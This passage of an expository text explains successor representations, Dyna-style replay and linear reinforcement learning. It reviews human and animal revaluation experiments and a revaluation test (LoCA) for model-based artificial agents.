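The researchers compared two ways of using this memory. One learner stored the transitions that led to reward, and the other stored those nearest the start, whether or not they led to reward. Each made 200 trips through a small branching maze, then 200 more after the reward moved to a different branch. In a version with two choices per trip and a memory that held four transitions, storing the rewarded route worked better while the reward stayed in place. After the reward moved, the learner that stored transitions near the start did better for about 25 trips before the other overtook it.

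The simulation leaves out the hardest part of adapting to a change, which is detecting that cached values are stale. When the reward moves, the program resets every cached value to zero for both learners.

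## People tested with three kinds of change

A learner can also store a forecast of how often it will visit each state and keep the rewards in a separate list. Dayan proposed this *successor representation* (SR) in 1993. It holds more information than a single cached value but less than a full model. The learner finds the value of an action by combining the forecast with the current rewards, which takes much less computation than a search and still reflects changes in reward immediately. But the forecast can also go out of date, and different changes make it wrong than make a cached value wrong. Researchers have used this difference to test whether people rely on such forecasts.

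### A table of expected visits

The SR is a table, M, with a row for each state the learner might start from and a column for each state it might visit. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines the entry for starting state s and later state s′ as

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the learner is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The entry is therefore the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits counting for less. E is the expectation if the learner keeps following its current policy.

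The value of a state is the sum of these expected visits, each multiplied by the reward in the state visited. *Reward Bases* shows why. Let r be the list of rewards and T the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the present policy. The expected reward one step ahead is Tr, two steps ahead it is T²r, and so on. Adding these up with the usual discounting gives

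V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves r as it is. If γ is below 1, or if every trip comes to an end, the series in brackets adds up to (I − γT)⁻¹.

A learner that knew T could calculate M from this formula. It can also learn M from experience, without storing T, by a version of TD learning. After moving from s to s′, it updates the whole row for s:

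M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [ e(s) + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

Here e(s) is a row with 1 in the column for s and 0 everywhere else. The rule is the same as the one for cached values, except that it counts visits instead of rewards.

To choose at the start of the maze, the learner needs a row for each action, beginning with the room the action leads to. After full training, the row for Left contains 1 for room A, 1 for box X and 0 for everything else. The row for Right contains 1 for room B, 1 for box Y and 0 for everything else. If box X holds a reward of 10 and box Y a reward of 4, the value of Left is 10 and the value of Right is 4.

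The SR has an advantage only once something changes, because learning the forecast takes as many trips as learning the cached values did. With α at 0.5, Left's forecast of X is 0 after the first trip, then 0.25, 0.5 and about 0.69. Each number is Left's cached value after the same trip in the original training, divided by 10.

### Three changes in the maze

Suppose again that X holds 10 and Y holds 4, and that the learner is fully trained. The experimenter then makes one change, and the learner discovers it without making the turn at the start.

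If the reward in box X falls to 1, the learner updates one entry in its list of rewards. The row for Left still correctly predicts a visit to X, so the learner now values Left at 1 and turns Right.

The experimenter could instead swap the doors, so that room A leads to Y and room B to X. The learner walks through both rooms and updates their rows, but not the rows for Left and Right, because it has not taken either action since the swap. It still predicts that Left leads to X, so it turns Left and gets a reward of 4 instead of 10.

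For the last change, room B has another box, Z, which was empty during training. The learner always went to Y from room B, so Right's row has 1 for Y and 0 for Z. The experimenter now puts 20 in box Z. The learner enters the 20 in its list of rewards but multiplies it by a forecast of 0 visits, so Right stays at 4. The SR fails even though only a reward has changed, because the new reward makes a different choice best in room B.

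| Change | Correct values of Left and Right | SR values of Left and Right | SR learner's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: X falls from 10 to 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | Right (correct) |
| Transition: A leads to Y, B leads to X | 4 and 10 | 10 and 4 | Left (wrong) |
| Policy: Z rises from 0 to 20 | 10 and 20 | 10 and 4 | Left (wrong) |

A learner with cached values turns Left in all three cases, while a planner chooses correctly in all three. An SR learner could also choose correctly in the last two if it looked one step ahead, to the room, and used that room's updated row. If each path had one more room, looking one step ahead would reach a row that was still out of date.

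### Swapped rewards and swapped pictures

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues compared reward and transition revaluation in people. Each of 58 participants played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, and then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence. In eight games the rewards at the end had swapped, and in another eight the final pictures had swapped but kept their old rewards. Nothing had changed in the other four. Participants then rated which of the two opening pictures led to more reward.

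Either swap reverses the values of the opening pictures by the same amount. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which applies a different model to this task, notes that researchers traditionally took success after either swap as a sign of model-based learning.

People changed their ratings more after the reward swap than after the picture swap, and barely changed them in the unchanged games. The difference between the two swaps was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The reward swap differed from no change by about 1.3 standard deviations and the picture swap by about 1.2. People also answered more slowly after a picture swap than after a reward swap.

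People adjusted more to swapped rewards than to swapped transitions. Cached values alone would have produced no adjustment to either swap, and planning alone would have produced equal adjustment to both. A mixture of the two can't explain the difference, because adding cached values weakens both adjustments equally. A successor representation (SR) can explain it, but so can a planner that learns new rewards quickly and new transitions slowly.

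### A reward that changes the later choice

Momennejad's group ran a second experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the best choices in training, which left 88. Players moved through the rooms of a castle. From room 1 they went to room 2 or room 3, and from there to one of three end rooms containing rewards. During training the best reward was in room 6, which players could reach only through room 3.

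Each person played four games, one with each kind of change and one in which the best choice stayed the same. In the middle phase, players never started from room 1, but afterward they made a single choice there. In the policy game, a large reward appeared in room 4, which players could reach through room 2 but until then had little reason to visit.

The researchers compared the odds that a player would switch to the other room (the number who switched divided by the number who did not).

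| Change | Odds of switching, as a multiple of the odds without a change |
|---|---|
| Reward | About 22 |
| Policy | About 12 |
| Transition | About 10 |

People were significantly more likely to switch after the reward change than after the policy or transition change, and switching did not differ significantly between those two. A planner that is slow only at learning transitions should have handled the policy change as well as the reward change, since both involve learning a new reward and leave the transitions unchanged. An SR learner should have trouble with the policy change, as people did.

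However, a pure SR learner would have switched no more often after the policy and transition changes than without a change, and people switched far more often. Momennejad and colleagues therefore concluded that people combine an SR with planning, or update the SR by replaying remembered experience. People answered more slowly after picture swaps, which suggests that they planned more when their forecast was wrong.

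These results are good evidence that people use something besides cached values and step-by-step planning, but the comparison used to rule out slow transition learning is weaker. It uses only one choice per person in each game, and finding no significant difference between policy and transition changes does not show that people find them equally hard. Some planners may also have forgotten how to reach a room they had seldom visited, which would make the policy change hard for them even if they did not use a successor representation.

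### When people pass the policy test

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern from a larger experiment with an extended version of the castle task. The 520 participants, half of them high-risk drinkers, searched either a virtual apartment for cash or a virtual bar for drinks. The researchers first looked for signs of an SR in the 130 low-risk drinkers who searched the apartment.

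Each apartment had ten rooms and four possible paths. Participants followed each path once on their first four trips, then chose for themselves on the next 20. They then made nine trips that started partway along a path, during which a reward or the connections between rooms changed. Back in the first room, they chose a path five times without seeing the result. The team excluded anyone who had not favoured the best path by the end of training.

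People changed paths far more often after a reward change than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. They did about as well after a policy change as after a reward change, with no significant difference. After a transition change, they switched no more often than in the control condition. In a 2017 study, people found policy changes about as hard as transition changes and coped with both to some extent.

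None of the models the team had chosen beforehand could explain this pattern. In simulations, a standard SR learner also had trouble with the initial task of learning the best path, and it handled reward changes better than transition changes only if it heavily discounted distant visits. The researchers then looked for other explanations and found two. One was the planner that learns transitions slowly, which the 2017 experiment had seemed to rule out.

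The other explanation was an SR based on a random policy, which forecasts visits as if the learner chose at random at every step. In the maze, Right's row would contain ½ for Y and ½ for Z. When Z rises to 20, Right is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 20 = 12, more than the 10 for Left, so the learner turns Right. The learner would still fail if the experimenter swapped the doors. Participants might have formed such a forecast on the first four trips, when they had to take every path equally often.

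Musial and colleagues prefer the random-policy SR, but their evidence for it is not strong. The best-fitting model combined model-free learning with a random-policy SR that stored forecasts for only four rooms. Across all 520 people, its Bayesian information criterion was 126, against 131 for a mixture of model-free learning and the slow-learning planner. The team had not preregistered either model.

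They also point out that people chose faster after transition changes (529 milliseconds on average) than after reward changes (576) or policy changes (596). They argue that a planner has to do demanding calculations whatever has changed, while the choice is easy for an SR learner when neither its forecast nor its rewards have changed. But nothing has changed for a planner that has not learned the new transitions either, so its choice should be just as easy. As the team suggests, giving people more trips through the altered rooms would be a better test, because a slow planner would eventually learn the new connections and choose correctly from the first room, while an SR learner would not.

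The random-policy SR also weakens the 2017 argument because, as Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, it would have passed that policy test too. The 2017 players' trouble with the policy change therefore suggests that they used a forecast based on their own past choices, while the 2026 players seem to have used something less dependent on their past choices.

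The 2026 team expected high-risk drinkers to rely more on the SR, as a subtle kind of habit, but found no such difference. They also included a *reduced SR*, which forecasts visits only to places that held rewards in training. A learner using it should be worse at noticing a reward in a room that used to be empty, but people handled that change about as well as an ordinary reward change.

Both groups adapted less well to changed rewards in the bar, and the fitted models gave more weight to cached values there. Musial and colleagues suggest that people who drink may have learned to distrust their mental maps in bars, because alcohol impairs the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation. This would be arbitration by reliability, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

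### How people learn a forecast

Under the TD rule for M, Left's forecast of X is still 0 after the first trip, because the learner updates Left's row before it reaches the box. A learner could avoid this delay by keeping an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the states it has just passed through, and updating all of them at every step. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the trace fades. When λ is 0, the trace holds only the latest state and the forecast stays at 0 after the first trip, but when λ is 0.75, the forecast rises to 0.375 on that trip.

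Most researchers had assumed that λ was 0. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, estimated it from the reaction times of 535 people. Each person saw a sequence of 1,500 pictures and pressed the right keys for each as fast as possible. The order came from a random walk through a network in which only certain pictures could follow each one. People respond faster to pictures they expect, so their reaction times indicate what they were forecasting.

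The estimates of λ were between 0.64 and 0.79 in three kinds of network, so people seem to have learned their forecasts mainly through traces. A more direct test also supported this. People saw picture S, then another picture, then T. When they later saw S again, they responded to T about 30 milliseconds faster than they did without that earlier sequence, so one pass had been enough to link S to T across the picture in between. A similar comparison showed no significant sign of the step-by-step copying between rows that the ordinary TD rule uses.

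A model based only on how recently each picture had appeared explained people's reaction times better than the SR did. The best model combined the two, so the SR accounted for something that recency did not. But participants only identified pictures, so the results can't show whether people use such predictions to choose between rewards.

Traces do not solve the swapped-doors problem either. A learner that starts in room A has no trace of having turned Left, so it does not update Left's row. Traces would help it recover only once it was making whole trips again.

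The network experiments also show that people forecast beyond the next picture. In some networks, the pictures form clusters and mostly lead to others in the same cluster. People slow down when the sequence crosses into another cluster, even when that step is as likely as any other, because a forecast over several steps contains few visits to other clusters. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (Wientjes and Holroyd, 2024) connects this sensitivity to clusters with the way people divide a task such as cooking dinner into subtasks.

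### Maps in the hippocampus and nearby

Some of the brain evidence for the SR comes from place cells, which are cells in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Models that use an SR reproduce many features of their firing. Momennejad and colleagues also cite brain scans of people learning sequences, in which the similarity between activity patterns in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex resembled an SR.

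The hippocampus may be able to learn such forecasts without a TD rule. Musial and colleagues describe a form of hippocampal plasticity that can link events up to six seconds apart after a single experience. This plasticity, together with replay, might build an SR-like map from only a few trips.

Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fit an ordinary SR less well. Each cell fires at regularly spaced points across a room. Some theories treat this spacing as a compressed version of the SR, in which case it should change when the animal adopts a new route. Piray and Daw describe an experiment by Derdikman and others that tested rats in a maze of parallel corridors and in an open room where they had learned to run the same back-and-forth route. The grid patterns changed when the walls were present, but not when the rats ran the trained route without them. The cells seem to represent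 where a rat could go, regardless of the route it usually takes.

### Keeping several forecasts

The SR depends on the learner's policy because it is built from the table T, which depends on that policy. Piray and Daw write that a stored SR helps with replanning only when the new policy resembles the old one. Two animals that have explored the same maze in different ways should therefore adapt differently to a new reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* examines this in latent learning, where an animal learns its surroundings before it has a reward to find.

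A learner could get round the problem by storing forecasts for several policies. Computer scientists do this with *successor features*, which also make the method practical when there are too many states for a table. Instead of counting visits, the learner forecasts the discounted totals of some features of the states it will visit. Suppose that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of its features φ(s), with weights w. The value of action a under policy π is then

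Qᵖ(s, a) = ψᵖ(s, a) · w

where the superscript p marks the policy and ψᵖ is the forecast of features under it. The SR is the special case with one feature for each state. The separate forecasts of salt and sugar in the *Reward Bases* model have the same form, with the body's needs as the weights.

In *generalised policy improvement*, the learner works out the value of each action under every stored policy, keeps the highest value for each action, and picks the action whose highest value is largest. In the maze, the learner might have one forecast from trips to Y and another from earlier trips to Z. When Z rises to 20, Right is worth 4 under the first policy and 20 under the second. The learner uses the 20 and turns Right.

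If the forecasts and weights are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. But the learner can use Z only if one of its stored policies goes there. Swapping the doors would make all the stored forecasts wrong.

### A map that assumes a default policy

Piray and Daw propose storing a single map based on a fixed *default policy*, such as choosing at random, and using it to find new policies. The random-policy SR has a similar map, but it values room B as if the learner will choose at random there. When Z holds 20, it values the room at 12 instead of 20, which is still enough to make the learner turn Right. If Z had risen only to 14, the estimate would be 9 and the learner would turn Left.

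Their method, called linear reinforcement learning, changes the problem slightly. The learner pays a cost for departing from the default policy, and the cost grows as its choices differ more from the default. With this cost, the value of room B when Z holds 20 is

v(B) = λ ln[ ½ exp(4/λ) + ½ exp(20/λ) ]

where λ now sets how heavily the cost counts, and has nothing to do with traces. With λ at 1, room B is worth 19.3, which is the 20 in box Z minus 0.7 for always choosing Z over a default of half and half. If Z held 14, the room would be worth 13.3, and the learner would still correctly turn Right.

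The halves in this formula are the same weights that the random-policy SR stores. The difference is that the learner averages the exponentials of the rewards, and this makes the largest reward dominate. With λ at 1, the equation for the whole maze is

exp(v) = D P exp(r)

where r lists the rewards in the end states and P contains the default probabilities of stepping into them. D is the *default representation*, which measures how closely the other states are connected under the default policy, including any costs along the way. Neither D nor P depends on the rewards at the ends, so the learner can use the same map after any of them changes.

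In simulations, this method found paths with nearly the lowest total penalty through a tree with seven levels of choices and random penalties. It also found the shortest path between every pair of places in a 10-by-10 maze and passed both the reward and policy tests.

Swapped doors or a new wall would still make D wrong. Piray and Daw show that the learner can repair it with a correction:

D_new = D_old + D_change

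The correction takes little computation if only a few states have new connections. An SR learner could make a similar correction, but its forecast would still be based on the old policy.

People in the 2026 experiment do not seem to have made this kind of repair, because they did no better after a transition change than in the control condition. Like them, a default representation without the repair would succeed after reward and policy changes and fail after transition changes. It would not explain why people tested in 2017 found the policy change harder than the reward change.

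The method can also go wrong when actions have random results, because it treats every transition as something the learner can control. Piray and Daw give an example in which an action leads to a state where a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 are equally likely, whatever the learner does. The method behaves as if the learner could choose the gain, so it prefers that action to a better one. They predict that people will either make the same mistake or take longer because they fall back on step-by-step planning. In 2021, they knew of no test of this prediction.

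The default policy might also drift with practice towards what the learner usually does. Suppose that after long training the default in room B is to choose Y 99% of the time, and Z then rises to 20. With λ at 1, room B is still worth about 15.4, so the learner turns Right. With λ at 5, the room is worth only about 5.1, compared with 16.7 if the default there were even, and the learner is more likely to turn Left unless its default at the start already favours Right.

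Piray and Daw suggest that some habits work like this, as a pull towards familiar actions that a large enough reward can overcome. In their simulation of a building with four rooms, long training helped the learner when the goal moved within the same room, but when the goal moved to a different room, the trained learner tended to go into the old room first.

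## Revising stored values during rest

A learner can also correct its stored values between choices. If it has a model of the maze, it can simulate turning Left, look up where that leads, and update the stored value of Left as if it had gone there. Richard Sutton built a family of algorithms called Dyna on this idea around 1990. A Dyna learner chooses by looking up stored values, as a model-free learner does, but those values can already reflect changes it has never encountered on a trip from the start of the maze.

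### How Dyna works

Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) describes a learner that does no planning between seeing its situation and acting. All the planning goes into preparing the cached values. In the version called Dyna-Q, the learner repeats four steps:

1. It takes a real action and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates the cached value of that action.
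3. It records in its model what the action led to.
4. It picks a remembered state and action, looks up the result in the model, and updates the cached value of that action too. It does this k times before acting again.

The update rule is the same for real and simulated experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward r and next state s′ come from the world in a real step and from the model in a simulated one. Unlike in Daw's theory, planning therefore does not compete with caching for control of behaviour.

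The learner that started in room A has found that box X now holds 1 instead of 10. Its cached values are 1 for room A, 10 for Left and 4 for Right. Its model still correctly shows that Left leads to room A with no reward on the way. A simulated turn Left gives an error of 0 + 1 − 10 = −9, so with α at 0.5 the cached value of Left falls to 5.5. Another simulated turn lowers it to 3.25, below the 4 for Right, so the learner turns Right on its first real trip, without the two bad trips it would otherwise have made in the maze.

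Dyna also helps the learner that found 20 in box Y but would otherwise have kept turning Left indefinitely for a reliable 10. One simulated turn Right raises its cached value of Right from 4 to 12, which is more than the 10 for Left, so it switches to Right.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton measured how much simulated experience speeds up ordinary learning. He used Dyna-AHC, an early version of Dyna that stores a policy separately from its values, to find a goal in a 6-by-9 grid with barriers. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, it had already learned what to do in much of the grid, while a learner without simulation had learned only the last step to the goal.

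### Testing people for a trained cache

Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), designed a task in which a Dyna learner should change its choice but a purely model-free learner and a correct planner should not. People first made 20 choices between pictures A and B, without rewards, and learned that A led to a green screen and B to a blue one. The next 20 choices ended after the first step, and A paid 2 cents while B paid 1. Another 30 choices started on either the green screen, where the better picture paid 2 cents, or the blue screen, where the better picture paid 25. Finally, people chose between A and B ten more times, without seeing their winnings.

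A model-free learner should keep choosing A, because it has never received the 25 cents after choosing B. A planner should also keep choosing A, because the final choices again end after one step. In a Dyna learner, simulated experience adds the later rewards to the cached values, which move towards 2 + 2 = 4 for A and 1 + 25 = 26 for B. The learner then picks B even though it can no longer earn the 25 cents, because a cached value is a total that doesn't show which steps the rewards came from.

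Some participants also counted high-pitched tones while ignoring low ones, which was meant to leave them less capacity for planning. In the first three experiments, they did this while learning the rewards on the green and blue screens, and in the last two, they did it while making the final choices.

| Experiment and condition | Chose B before | Chose B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no counting | 12% | 56% |
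| 1: counting while learning | 11% | 41% |
| 2: 30 learning trials, no counting | 12% | 53% |
| 2: 30 learning trials, counting | 13% | 33% |
| 2: 50 learning trials, no counting | 11% | 45% |
| 2: 50 learning trials, counting | 10% | 54% |
| 3: counting while learning, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3: counting while learning, then rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4A: no counting | 17% | 55% |
| 4A: counting during the final choices | 12% | 46% |
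| 4B: no counting | 10% | 46% |
| 4B: counting during the final choices | 8% | 48% |

People moved towards B in every condition. In the first experiment, with 119 participants, counting reduced the shift from 44 percentage points to 30, a difference that only just reached significance. In the second, with 172 participants, counting reduced the shift after 30 learning trials but not after 50. Gershman and colleagues suggest that counting slows the training of the cache, so people who count need more time.

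The third experiment tested whether time alone would help. All 106 participants counted tones while learning. Some then sat quietly for three minutes listening to a piano piece by Prokofiev. They shifted by 43 points, compared with 28 for those who continued without a break. Gershman and colleagues report this difference as significant, although the degrees of freedom they give are too high for 106 people.

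If people had worked out the two-step values while making the final choices, counting during those choices should have interfered. Counting made no significant difference to the 40 people in experiment 4A or the 92 in 4B, and Bayesian tests favoured no effect by factors of about four and five.

### Other ways to reach the same choice

The results support the idea that a planner trains cached values, but Gershman and colleagues accept that other explanations remain. People may have planned two steps ahead by mistake, because the researchers had first told them to consider the rewards on both screens, and the final instructions in most of the experiments did not clearly cancel this. But the shift was about as large in experiment 4B, where the researchers told people that their winnings no longer depended on second-stage choices. Slower responses would also have been a sign of extra planning,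 but in the first experiment people who shifted more did not respond more slowly.

Planning errors would also explain the effect of counting if counting made people learn the later rewards less well. In the first experiment, people who counted picked the better picture on 70% of learning trials, and the others did so on 84%. But in the second experiment, counting also impaired learning over 50 trials but did not reduce the shift to B.

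The counting test in experiments 4A and 4B is not decisive, because people made the same final choice ten times and could have planned once, then repeated the answer. They might also have used a successor representation, which takes little effort at the moment of choice. That would explain the shift and why counting at the end did not reduce it, but it gives no obvious reason for a rest to help. The rest may have let people recover from counting, or given them time to think deliberately about the game. Deliberate thought would still revise a value before the choice, but by a different process from automatic replay.

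### Signs of replay in the brain

Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, looked for replay during rest in brain scans of 24 people. In each of four games, participants went left or right from a starting picture to one of two other pictures, where they chose again and found money. They then practised only the later choices, with three 30-second rests. In two of the games, the rewards changed during this practice so that the opposite choice at the starting picture became better. Participants then returned to the starting picture and chose four times without feedback.

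The starting picture was a face and the later pictures were scenes, or the other way round. The researchers used scans from a separate task to train a classifier to recognise the brain activity that each category produces. They then applied it to scans from the rests, leaving out the first ten seconds to avoid activity left over from the last picture. The category of the starting picture never appeared during this practice, so signs of that category during a rest suggested that the person was recalling the start.

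In the games with changed rewards, people with stronger signs of the starting category during rest were more likely to switch to the better first choice (rank correlation 0.54). The correlation was −0.13 in the control games, a significant difference. Signs of the later pictures' category did not significantly predict switching, so the result does not seem to reflect general engagement with the task. This correlation appeared mainly in games where the rewards also varied at random, but the difference between those games and the ones without random variation was not significant.

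This fits Dyna well, because a learner has to recall the starting choice to update its value. But the classifier detected only a category, so it could not tell whether people were replaying the choice, its result and the new reward in order. Replay might also have strengthened their memory of where each choice led, helping them plan at the test without changing a cached value. Momennejad and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. Stronger evidence is hard to get even in animals. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* notes that it is difficult to show that replay itself changes behaviour, because an animal's intentions and history influence what it replays.

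### Which experiences to replay

Simulated experience is useful only if the learner picks the right experiences to simulate. A learner that has seen the new reward of 1 in box X only through a window still has cached values of 10 for both room A and Left. If it simulates the turn Left first, the error is 0 (reward) + 10 (room A) − 10 (Left) = 0, so it learns nothing. It has to update room A before simulating Left can have any effect. In a large maze, if a learner picks experiences at random, most of its updates change nothing for the same reason.

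*Prioritised sweeping*, which computer scientists introduced in 1993, puts the updates in a better order. The learner gives each state and action a priority equal to the size of its error:

priority = | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

The learner updates the action with the highest priority, then recalculates the priority of every action that leads there. After the look through the window, the step from room A to box X has a priority of |1 − 10| = 9, while Left has a priority of 0. If the learner uses a step size of 1 for simulated experience, the first update lowers the value of room A to 1. This raises the priority of Left to 9, and the next update lowers the value of Left to 1. In maze tasks, this method often finds the best path five to ten times as fast as random replay.

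The scans gave some support to the idea that surprise prompts replay. In games where the rewards changed, signs of the starting category were strongest in the first rest, when the new rewards were most surprising, and were weaker by the third. People with stronger brain responses to prediction errors, in areas including the anterior cingulate cortex and the basal ganglia, also tended to show more replay and more switching. However, most of the errors occurred because rewards were better than expected, so the experiment could not separate the effect of surprise from the effect of a better outcome.

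A large error isn't always worth correcting. If box X rises from 10 to 12, the cached value of Left is out of date but the learner should turn Left anyway. *Exploring replay* explains how Mattar and Daw combined Dyna with prioritised sweeping in 2018 to take this into account. Their rule ranks each possible update by

priority = gain × need

The gain is the extra reward the learner would earn on each visit to a state because the update improves its choice there. The need is the expected number of future visits to that state, discounted as in a successor representation. When X falls to 1, correcting Left makes the learner turn Right and earn 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3. When X rises to 12, correcting Left doesn't change the learner's choice, so the gain is 0. An update for a maze the learner will never enter again has a need of 0, however large its gain.

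Mattar and Daw's simulated learner replayed routes in both directions. After an unexpected reward, the gain was high for the steps that had just led to it, and replay ran backwards from the goal. Before a trip, the need was high for the places ahead, and replay ran forwards. Place cells in rats show both patterns. But to calculate the gain exactly, a learner has to know what an update would change before performing it, so choosing updates this way would save little work. The rule describes which memories would be best to replay, but not how a brain could find them.

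More recent work suggests that no single priority explains what animals replay. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* gives reward prediction errors a central role, but also lists evidence that replay is influenced by novelty, expected reward, and how often or how strongly an animal experienced something. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* reports that animals replay routes they have never taken and sometimes favour routes they have not taken recently. It proposes instead that replay occurs because a context brings back related memories. If so, some replay may not be selected for its use in updating values.

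### A blocked path and a new shortcut

Replay can only update stored values with information the model already contains. Sutton tested what happens when the model is out of date by changing two mazes while the learners were running. Each learner made ten simulated steps for every real one.

In the blocking maze, the learners had 1,000 steps to learn a short path to the goal. Sutton then closed that path and opened a longer one on the other side of the barrier. The learners' models still predicted that the short path was open, so they walked into the barrier and got no reward. These failures corrected the models, and simulated experience passed the correction back to earlier choices. Dyna-Q reliably found the other path after about 800 steps. But Dyna-AHC got almost no reward in the 2,000 steps after the change, so simulated experience did not guarantee recovery.

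In the shortcut maze, Sutton gave the learners 3,000 steps to learn a long path, then opened a shorter one while leaving the long one open. Ordinary Dyna-Q never switched. Its predictions about the long path were still correct, so they produced no errors, and its model still had a wall where the shortcut was. More planning only strengthened its preference for the long path. An occasional random step wouldn't have helped much either, because finding the shortcut took a series of steps away from the usual route.

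Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, gives the learner a reason to check old information. For every state and action, it counts the number of time steps n since it last really tried that action there. It then adds a bonus to the reward in its updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + ε√n + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The constant ε sets the size of the bonus. Simulated experience passes the bonuses back through the maze, so the learner can plan a long detour to test something far away. It can also simulate actions it has never tried.

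In the two-box maze, suppose that Y has risen to 20, but the learner has not seen this and keeps turning Left for 10. If ε is 0.1, then after 900 moves without going right, each of the two steps on that side carries a bonus of 0.1 × √900 = 3. The two bonuses raise the value of Right from 4 to 10, which equals the value of Left apart from Left's own small bonus. Soon afterwards the learner tries Right and finds the 20.

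Dyna-Q+ was the only one of Sutton's three learners to find the shortcut. But it keeps checking even when nothing has changed, so it earned reward at a slightly lower rate than it could have on the long path. Sutton expected it to eventually do worse than ordinary Dyna-Q in a world that stayed the same. He suggested that a further learning process could adjust ε to how often the environment changes.

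## Planning agents that fail to replan

Sutton's learners kept their models in tables, with a separate entry for each action in each square. Tables become impractical when a learner sees its surroundings as images, because there are too many possible images to list. Deep reinforcement learning agents instead train neural networks, called *world models*, to predict the next state and reward. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers gave a revaluation test to three well-known agents with world models, MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2. All three failed, although agents with world models should do well in such a test.

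### A revaluation test for artificial agents

Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test in *The LoCA Regret* (2020) and based it on experiments with rats and people. The environment has two rewarding end states, T1 and T2. T1 lies inside a small area, the T1-zone, which the agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases.

| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training trips start |
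|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the T1-zone |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

The T1-zone corresponds to room A in the two-box maze. In Phase 2 the agent finds out that T1 has become worse, but it never travels to the T1-zone and never sees T2. It gets no signal that a new phase has begun.

Only one reward changes, but the best direction changes almost everywhere. One version of the test uses a grid with a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward loses half its value over about 23 steps. In Phase 1, an agent should head for T1 unless T2 is at least 23 steps nearer. After the change, it should head for T2 unless T1 is at least 23 steps nearer.

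At intervals, the experimenters turn off all learning and let the agent make some trips from other starting points. Because the agent can't learn during these trips, the experimenters don't need to withhold the reward the way researchers do when they test rats with a lever that delivers nothing.

Van Seijen's group scored agents only in Phase 3, by how often they reached T2 within a time limit. The total shortfall from a perfect score was the "LoCA regret", which is 0 for an agent that has already adapted by the end of Phase 2. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes several faults in this score. It depended on the time limit and the starting points, and random transitions in an environment could take even a perfect agent to T1. A low regret above 0 was also hard to interpret, since an agent that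 explores well or has learned useful features may relearn quickly in Phase 3 without any planning.

They therefore compared the agent's average reward with the best possible in every phase. An agent passes if it comes close to the best in both Phase 1 and Phase 2, and fails if it does so only in Phase 1. If it can't learn the first task, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 became a control, like checking whether rats will still eat the pellets. An agent that does badly in Phase 3, despite having experience of the whole environment, has some more general difficulty with the new rewards.

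### Three planners that learn equally well

Wan's group first tested three simple planners that stored everything in tables. The test environment was a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Each planner learned a model from experience and chose its moves by looking ahead in the model, adding the predicted reward to the cached value of the predicted state. After every move, it updated one cached value by applying the Bellman equation (or a two-step version of it) to the model's estimates of rewards and transitions. The planners differed in which state they updated and how far ahead the model predicted.

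| Model predicts | State the planner updates | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | One picked at random | Learned the task | Adapted |
| One step ahead | The one it is in | Learned the task | Failed |
| Two steps ahead | One picked at random | Learned the task | Failed |

All three learned the first task at about the same speed, so nobody could have predicted from Phase 1 which would adapt. They also all reached the best policy in Phase 3.

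The first planner works like Dyna. While it moves around inside the T1-zone, it keeps updating the values of states all over the grid. What it learns about T1 spreads outwards through these cached values until heading for T2 has the higher value in most states.

The second planner has an equally good model but updates only the value of the state it is in. During Phase 2 that state is always inside the zone, so cached values outside the zone don't change, which is Wan's first failure mode. The planner would have passed the revaluation test in the two-box maze, where one step of lookahead is enough, but most squares in the grid are many steps from the zone.

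Suppose the border square, just outside the zone, is six steps from T1 and has a cached value of about 3.4, while the next square out has a value of about 3.3. The value of the square just inside the zone has fallen to about 0.9. From the border square, the planner ranks stepping back above entering the zone. From the next square out, it ranks the border square highest again.

This probably explains why a model-free learner, Sarsa(λ), earned more in Phase 2 than the two planners that failed. Sarsa(λ) kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, whereas the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. An agent that adapts in only part of the environment can therefore earn less than one that doesn't adapt at all.

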